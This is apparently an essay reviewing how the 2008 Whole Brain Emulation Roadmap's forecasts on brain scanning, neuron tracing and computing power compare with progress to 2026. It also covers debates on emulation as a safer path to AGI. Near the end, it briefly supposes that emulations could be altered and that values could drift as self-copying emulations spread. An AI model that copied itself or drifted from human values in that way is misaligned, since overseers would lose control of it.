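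Multi-beam microscopes were eventually built, though in a different form. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the German company Zeiss had a 61-beam model by 2015 and that the best machines now have 91 beams. Each beam is about forty times faster than the Roadmap assumed, so one microscope can peak at 3.6 billion voxels per second, compared with the one billion Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped for. But downtime and sample changes reduce the average to between 100 and 200 million. At that rate, a thousand of today's microscopes would need roughly 18 to 35 years for the job that was supposed to take less than four.

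### Tracing the neurons

To turn the images into a wiring diagram, a person or program has to identify which patches in adjacent slices belong to the same cell. An axon one millimetre long can run through 50,000 images, and a single mistake can attach the rest of it to the wrong neuron.

In 2008 people still did most of this tracing by hand, at one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A human brain has about 1.4×10^15 cubic micrometres, so even at the faster rate, tracing it would take about 160 billion person-years of nonstop work. Sandberg and Bostrom called manual tracing far too slow even for small pieces of cortex and assumed that software would take over. They were fairly confident that software could handle basic tracing, although many programs of the time looked for smooth cylinders and so had trouble with the knobs on a neuron's branches. They also mentioned programs trained on real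 examples as a more robust alternative.

That was the approach that worked. Neural networks now learn from neurons that people have traced, and label which voxels belong together across a whole volume. They still mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one, so people check the results. This checking, called proofreading, has replaced tracing as the main bottleneck.

The fruit fly shows how much time the change saved. When researchers first imaged a whole adult fly brain, in 2018, tracing a neuron took an average of 11.2 person-hours. A partial map in 2020 used automatic tracing and still needed 50 to 100 person-years of proofreading for about 22,000 neurons. The complete map, published in 2024, needed 33 person-years for about 140,000, or roughly half an hour each. At the Roadmap's hand-tracing rate, a fly brain would have taken at least 20,000 working years. (The comparison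 is a little unfair, because hand tracers were outlining every membrane in the tissue.)

Mammalian neurons are harder to proofread because they are larger and branch more intricately. Zanichelli and colleagues report that proofreading the local part of one large neuron's axon in the mouse cortex takes about 40 hours and costs around $400. The estimate comes from Thomas Macrina, who has a commercial interest in the subject because his company, Zetta AI, aligns, traces and proofreads such data for research groups (Princeton University, 2025).

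Newer software may cut this sharply. PATHFINDER proposes many ways of joining fragments, and a second network then judges which of the resulting shapes look like real neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. It is not yet clear how well it works on poorer images, where missing or damaged slices cause many of the errors.

### What researchers have mapped

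The largest maps that show individual synapses are still small:

| Tissue | Volume | Neurons | Proofread by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain of an adult fly | about 0.04 mm³ | about 140,000 | all |
| Mouse visual cortex | 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | about 1,700 axons by January 2025 |
| Human temporal cortex | about 1 mm³ | about 16,000 | 104 cells at first release |

Even the fly was a large undertaking. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of it, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). More than 150 scientists worked on the mouse sample for over seven years, according to the US National Institutes of Health press release *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception in the mouse brain*.

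The human sample came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. It is about 0.00007% of a brain and produced 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes) of data. The Roadmap judged the storage needs of a whole human brain well. It cited an estimate of a billion terabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues arrive at 2 to 2.8 billion. They add that compression can now shrink such images as much as 128-fold without harming the tracing.

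The next target is 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, the same volume as in the Roadmap's "near-term" example. The current projects are meant to image the whole block, whereas the Roadmap proposed imaging only a thousandth of it, so the delay is smaller than the matching volumes suggest. One of these projects, a $33 million effort led by Harvard, seems to have lost support when NIH changed its funding priorities in early 2025, although the work appears to be continuing.

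### What would a whole mouse brain cost?

A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres and has some 70 million neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging one would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron.

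These figures are rough. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Schons, estimate that proofreading would cost more than $1 billion. They calculate that imaging would take four years with twenty 91-beam microscopes, but elsewhere they say a five-year project would need 40 to 50. In all the estimates, proofreading with 2023 methods would cost several times as much as imaging. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain held for a whole brain, the Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading would fall to between $80 million and $250 million, about the same as for imaging.

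Better proofreading would not be enough for a human brain, which has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's. At the same price per cubic millimetre, the imaging alone would cost more than $500 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing it within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom had assumed a thousand.

### Swelling the tissue

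Light microscopes may offer a cheaper method. The Roadmap considered them useful mainly for tests and for identifying chemicals. In 2015 researchers introduced expansion microscopy, which is not on the Roadmap's list of scanning methods. They soak preserved tissue in a gel that swells in water and pulls everything inside it apart evenly. If the tissue grows 16-fold in each direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, which is far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them.

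One version, LICONN, reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres across and 50 in depth in mouse cortex, and the tracing was about as accurate as with electron microscopy. Because light microscopes can detect fluorescent labels, the same images also showed which synapses were excitatory and which inhibitory, and where cells had direct electrical connections. LICONN is still slow. At 17 million voxels per second, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 for a 91-beam electron microscope, but the light microscope is a standard instrument and costs far less.

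Faster light microscopes exist, but not at this resolution. One, called ExA-SPIM, images a whole expanded mouse brain in 24 hours per colour. Its resolution is close to that of McCormick's machine, so it too misses most of the wiring.

Expansion may also reduce proofreading. PRISM, a method from the non-profit E11 Bio, uses viruses to make each neuron produce its own combination of 18 marker proteins, which allows up to 2^18, or about 262,000, different labels. Software can then match two pieces of a neuron by their labels, even across a gap. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, PRISM made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than it was with single-colour labelling. E11 Bio (2024) expects PRISM to cut the cost of a whole-brain connectome at least 100-fold, but this is a forecast for its own product.

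Getting the labels into every cell is a serious obstacle. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one of the better viruses for the purpose reaches only 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. The cells also have to be alive to make the proteins, so a person would need the treatment before death, which removes one advantage of scanning a preserved brain.

### Have the visions of 2007 come true?

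In FHI's final report, Sandberg wrote that "many of the blue-sky visions of 2007 are now practical reality". He doesn't say which ones, and as a co-author of the Roadmap he is not a neutral judge. The 2025 figures are a fair test of his claim, since he has called the report by Zanichelli and colleagues the most useful quantitative update on the Roadmap he has seen.

His claim holds up well for the methods. Automatic slicing, multi-beam microscopes and tracing by software were prototypes or hopes in 2007, and laboratories now use all three. Sandberg and Bostrom had also proposed recording the activity of neurons in visual cortex and then mapping the same tissue. The mouse researchers did this with about 75,000 neurons, though in a tenth of the proposed volume.

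The forecast was too optimistic about how much brain tissue could be scanned. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that McCormick's or Hayworth's machine should make a detailed map of the brain's wiring possible "in the very near future", down to the links between minicolumns of the cortex. McCormick's machine could not have done this because it couldn't image synapses. Hayworth's approach could in principle, but nobody has yet mapped even a whole mouse brain at that level of detail.

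## When did the report expect a human emulation, and would AI come first?

Sandberg and Bostrom gave no date for the first human emulation, but they calculated when computers would be fast enough to run one. They concluded that if it is enough to model the voltages and currents in each part of every neuron (level 5), "full human brain emulations should be possible before mid-century". They concentrated on computers partly because these have a long record of steady improvement to extrapolate from. Progress in scanning and neuroscience is much harder to forecast because it depends on small groups with unreliable funding.

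### The calculation

The required computing speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), is the number of parts a model must update, multiplied by the operations each update takes and the number of updates per second. To estimate when a machine that fast would cost $1 million, Sandberg and Bostrom extended two trends in FLOPS per dollar. This figure grows tenfold every 3.7 years on the supercomputer trend and every 6.4 years on the trend for ordinary computers.

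| Level | Parts to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOPS | Date, supercomputer trend | Date, ordinary trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| 5 | 10^15 compartments | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| 6 | 10^18 concentrations | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The columns in the level 4 row multiply to 10^19, ten times the stated figure, so the row's dates should be about four or six years later.

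Level 5 assumes 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each:

Compartments: 10^11 × 10^4 = 10^15

Speed needed: 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 = 10^22 FLOPS

The supercomputer trend starts from Roadrunner, the world's fastest computer in 2008, at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It ran at about 10^15 FLOPS, so level 5 needs a machine ten million times faster, which is seven tenfold increases. At 3.7 years each, those would take about 26 years, until 2033 or 2034.

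But Roadrunner cost about $100 million, so 2033 is the date for a $100 million computer, although the column is labelled $1 million. By Sandberg and Bostrom's own price formula, $1 million would not buy enough speed until 2041. The mistake also affects their adjustment for a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion to spend. They subtract 11.1 years, which would bring level 5 forward to 2022. But $1 billion is only ten times the price of Roadrunner, so they should subtract 3.7 years, which gives 2030. The ordinary trend doesn't have this problem, and gives 2068 for $1 million and 2049 for $1 billion.

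On the fast trend, a human emulation would therefore arrive comfortably before mid-century, but on the slow trend it would arrive only a year before, and only with a budget of a billion dollars.

All these dates are estimates of when somebody could afford the computer, assuming that the scan and the model were ready. They also assume that computers keep improving for decades. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study that expected heat to limit the technology of the time to between 10^18 and 10^21 FLOPS, which is less than level 5 requires. They thought that another technology would replace it, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes, and listed candidates from optical computing to molecular electronics.

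### Hardware since 2008

Computers kept improving, but more slowly than the supercomputer trend predicted. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first machine to pass 10^18 FLOPS on the standard test in 2022. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, became the fastest on that test in November 2024.

| Computer | Year | FLOPS | Approximate price | FLOPS per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
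| Roadrunner | 2008 | 1.0 × 10^15 | $100 million | 10 million |
| Frontier | 2022 | 1.1 × 10^18 | $600 million | 1.8 billion |
| El Capitan | 2024 | 1.7 × 10^18 | $600 million | 2.9 billion |

Frontier arrived three years after the 2019 date for level 4 and cost six times as much as Roadrunner. Between Roadrunner and El Capitan, FLOPS per dollar grew about 280-fold in 16 years, or tenfold every 6.5 years. The supercomputer formula is now off by a factor of about a hundred. The ordinary trend, which Sandberg and Bostrom included as the cautious option, was close, if slightly pessimistic.

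If that slower trend continues from El Capitan, a computer for level 5 would cost $1 billion in the late 2040s and $1 million in the late 2060s. These dates may be too late, because the standard test uses high-precision arithmetic, and the chips that companies buy for AI are far cheaper per operation at lower precision. Sandberg and Bostrom had noticed something similar with graphics chips, and thought an emulation able to use them might gain several orders of magnitude in performance.

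### How much computing does a brain need?

The computing demands are less certain than the trends. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the same 10^15 compartments would take 1.2×10^18 FLOPS, almost ten thousand times less than in their main table. They seem to have multiplied by 1,200 operations per compartment and forgotten that these operations simulate only one millisecond. Correcting for that gives about 10^21 FLOPS, still a tenth of the figure in the main table.

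More importantly, a neuron may not need 10,000 compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the view that two to five are often enough to capture how a neuron's branches interact with its cell body. Using estimates for simple and five-compartment neurons, they calculate that each neuron requires 0.3 to 4 million FLOPS. That comes to about 10^14 for a mouse, compared with 10^19 by the Roadmap's method at level 5. At the newer rate, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need at most about 3.4×10^17 FLOPS, which Frontier could supply.

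These figures don't show that Frontier could emulate a human brain, because they leave out communication between processors. That communication is a large part of the problem, since each neuron sends its pulses to thousands of others, many on different chips. Zanichelli and colleagues now consider memory and communication the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal brains. One of the newest AI chips can do the arithmetic for a mouse brain, but it has only 0.288 terabytes of memory and the model needs 1 to 2.

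In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought processing would be a harder problem than memory. They expected $1 million to buy the 10,000 terabytes of memory for a level 5 human brain by 2019. At actual 2019 prices of about $3 a gigabyte, it would have cost about $30 million. They did notice that memory capacity was growing faster than access speed, and suggested spreading an emulation over many processors, each with its own memory.

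### Large simulations

In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on a cluster of 27 processors. It had 10^11 simple neurons and 10^15 synapses, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days. The model generated its connections at random each time they were needed instead of storing them. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that this makes the method of little use for copying a particular brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, human-scale runs are still feasibility tests with simplified neurons.

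Detailed models are much smaller. The Swiss Blue Brain Project was working on a column of 10,000 neurons when the Roadmap came out. The project's most important recent model covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The largest model at this level of detail appears to be a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners announced in November 2025. It has almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and runs on the supercomputer Fugaku.

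These numbers have grown less than one might expect. A 2006 simulation listed in the Roadmap already had 22 million neurons, though with only six compartments each. It took almost 100 minutes to simulate one second. Since then, researchers have used much of the extra computing power to make the neurons more realistic.

None of these models is an emulation, because none copies the wiring of an individual animal. The Blue Brain researchers placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual piece of cortex, joined them where their branches came close, and removed connections until their density matched experimental measurements. The model reproduced several laboratory results. But as with single neurons, other settings might have reproduced those results equally well, so this doesn't prove that the model works as the brain does.

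### Later forecasts

In 2014 Sandberg turned the Roadmap's method into a probability model. His program drew the level of detail, the budget and the pace of progress at random from plausible ranges, rather than fixing them, and recorded when everything needed for an emulation would be in place. Over thousands of runs, the median date was around 2060. The model improves on the original by including scanning and neuroscience as well as hardware, but the dates for those two were still his guesses.

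Other estimates differ by a century. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, whose median estimates were about 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. At a workshop in Berkeley in May 2024, some sixty researchers, entrepreneurs and funders discussed faster routes. Rao (2024) reports in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* that they roughly estimated a detailed human emulation would take ten years and cost $2–4 billion. A working group at the same meeting expected human data in 5 to 15 years.

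The Berkeley figures are hard to believe. Imaging alone would cost more than $500 billion at mouse-brain prices, so the budget depends on the cost falling more than a hundredfold. Participants hoped new methods would achieve this, including a combination of expansion microscopy and X-rays for which a dedicated facility might cost only $10–20 million. Nobody has yet mapped a mammal's brain this way. The survey is a better guide to what neuroscientists expect, though few of them work on emulation and a forecast for 2125 can't be very informative.

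The workshop also considered "lo-fi" emulation, which would train a neural network on recordings of a person's brain activity and behaviour without copying the wiring. Rao's summary table lists seven years and $1–2 billion for a human, but the lo-fi working group allowed up to 20 years. The result would probably be a simulation rather than an emulation under the Roadmap's definitions, because it need not work the way the brain does.

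### What the Roadmap said about AI

Sandberg and Bostrom thought emulation had one advantage over artificial intelligence (AI). Its goal was well defined, whereas nobody had a "clear metric" of how far AI was from success. The contrast has not held up well. Researchers can count the neurons they have mapped, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that there is still no standard test for an emulation. AI still has no agreed endpoint, but it has hundreds of benchmarks.

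In about a paragraph of other remarks on AI, the Roadmap says that some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulation would disappear if AI reached human level first. Powerful AI could also speed up neuroscience and so help achieve emulation for other purposes. Partial success with emulation could in turn help AI, for example if researchers learned to simulate the cortex's circuits and learning rules efficiently enough to use them as a general learning system.

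So far, AI has helped brain emulation research more than the reverse, especially in tracing neurons. Research on the circuits of the cortex has not yet led to a general learning system for AI.

### Gradual or sudden?

Whether society would get any warning of human emulation depends on which technology matures last. If computing power matures last, researchers would already have the scans and the models, and would emulate larger brains as computers improved, perhaps a mouse, then a cat, then a monkey. People would see human emulation coming years ahead.

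If the last obstacle is instead interpreting the scans or modelling neurons well enough, powerful computers and scanners would already exist when somebody solved it. Progress from simple animals to humans could then be fast, and a relatively small project might manage it. If the obstacle is scanning capacity, governments or investors could remove it by paying for more microscopes, so they would largely decide the pace.

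In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought that computing power and money for scanning were most likely to hold emulation back, which suggested that it would arrive gradually, or at least controllably. Interpreting the scans now looks like the harder problem, so a surprise is more likely than they expected. The surprise would probably be limited, because scanning a human brain is still so expensive that a breakthrough in interpretation would make it possible to emulate small animals years before people.

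### The Roadmap in debates about AI

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide audience, takes much of its account of emulation from the Roadmap, including the list of required capabilities. Bostrom was confident that emulation would not succeed within about a decade, because too many of the technologies it needed did not exist yet.

The Roadmap also influenced estimates of how much computing power AI would need. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used its figures among many others in a report on the computing power of the brain. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOPS was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra based a widely discussed AI forecast partly on that work. Carlsmith's figure is far below the Roadmap's 10^18 to 10^25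 for emulation because a program can do what a brain does without copying how the brain does it.

*Superintelligence* also asks whether people worried about AI should try to speed up emulation. An emulation might be safer than other AI because it would start with human motives and behave in ways that people understand. Bostrom had two main objections. Research on emulation might instead lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying a person and could be more dangerous than either emulation or AI that doesn't imitate the brain. Even if emulations came first, somebody would probably build other AI later, so humanity would face two risky transitions instead of one.

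### Emulation as a safer route

In May 2023 about thirty researchers met near Oxford to reconsider the question. Sandberg and Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute chaired the meeting. Emulation now seemed more urgent to the organisers because many people had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities, much sooner than before. The organisers suggested that an emulation would be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", and that such minds might reduce the danger from AGI that didn't share human values.

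They set three conditions for this strategy:

- AGI must not arrive extremely soon.
- A concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly.
- Speeding it up must not create other risks or ethical problems.

Some speakers were optimistic about the second condition. Robert McIntyre, of the brain-preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human within five years and thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Jacob Cannell, an independent researcher, argued that emulation would be viable only if it cost no more than AGI. That standard is hard to meet because the price of AI keeps falling.

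Bostrom's objection applies to the third condition. In its summary, the Foresight Institute acknowledges that understanding human cognition might speed up AI, and that some neurotechnology could lead quickly to non-human intelligence. It also records several replies. Emulation research could improve how people supervise AI and give it feedback during training. Knowledge of the human mind could help researchers give AI human values. In the long run, emulations might work on the safety problem themselves and help humans compete with AGI. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, stressed keeping technical insights confidential.

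These replies show that emulation research could help with safety, but not that it would do more good than harm. The objection has also weakened because AI has advanced very far without a detailed understanding of the cortex, so brain research now has less scope to speed up AI.

The claim that emulations would be safe by nature is also doubtful. People don't reliably use power well, and an emulation could be copied, altered or run at high speed. At the Berkeley workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford University accepted that emulations should start with human values but argued that these could drift, because the emulations best at surviving and copying themselves would become more common. Using emulations also raises an ethical problem. Robert Long, a philosopher who studies the welfare of AI systems, told the 2023 meeting that emulations would be an easy case for moral consideration because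 they would be so similar to humans. If so, copying them to work on AI safety would be hard to justify without their consent.

Despite these objections, the Foresight Institute (2025) still presented neurotechnology as a possible defence against AGI when it announced its next workshop.

The first condition now looks very hard to meet. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Even Ege Erdil, a more cautious researcher who debated on Patel's podcast that month, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. A ten-year emulation project started today would finish in 2036, and nobody has yet scanned a whole mouse brain in enough detail. AI might shorten the work considerably, as Sandberg and Bostrom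 foresaw, but an emulation that depends on very powerful AI would arrive too late to be an alternative to it.
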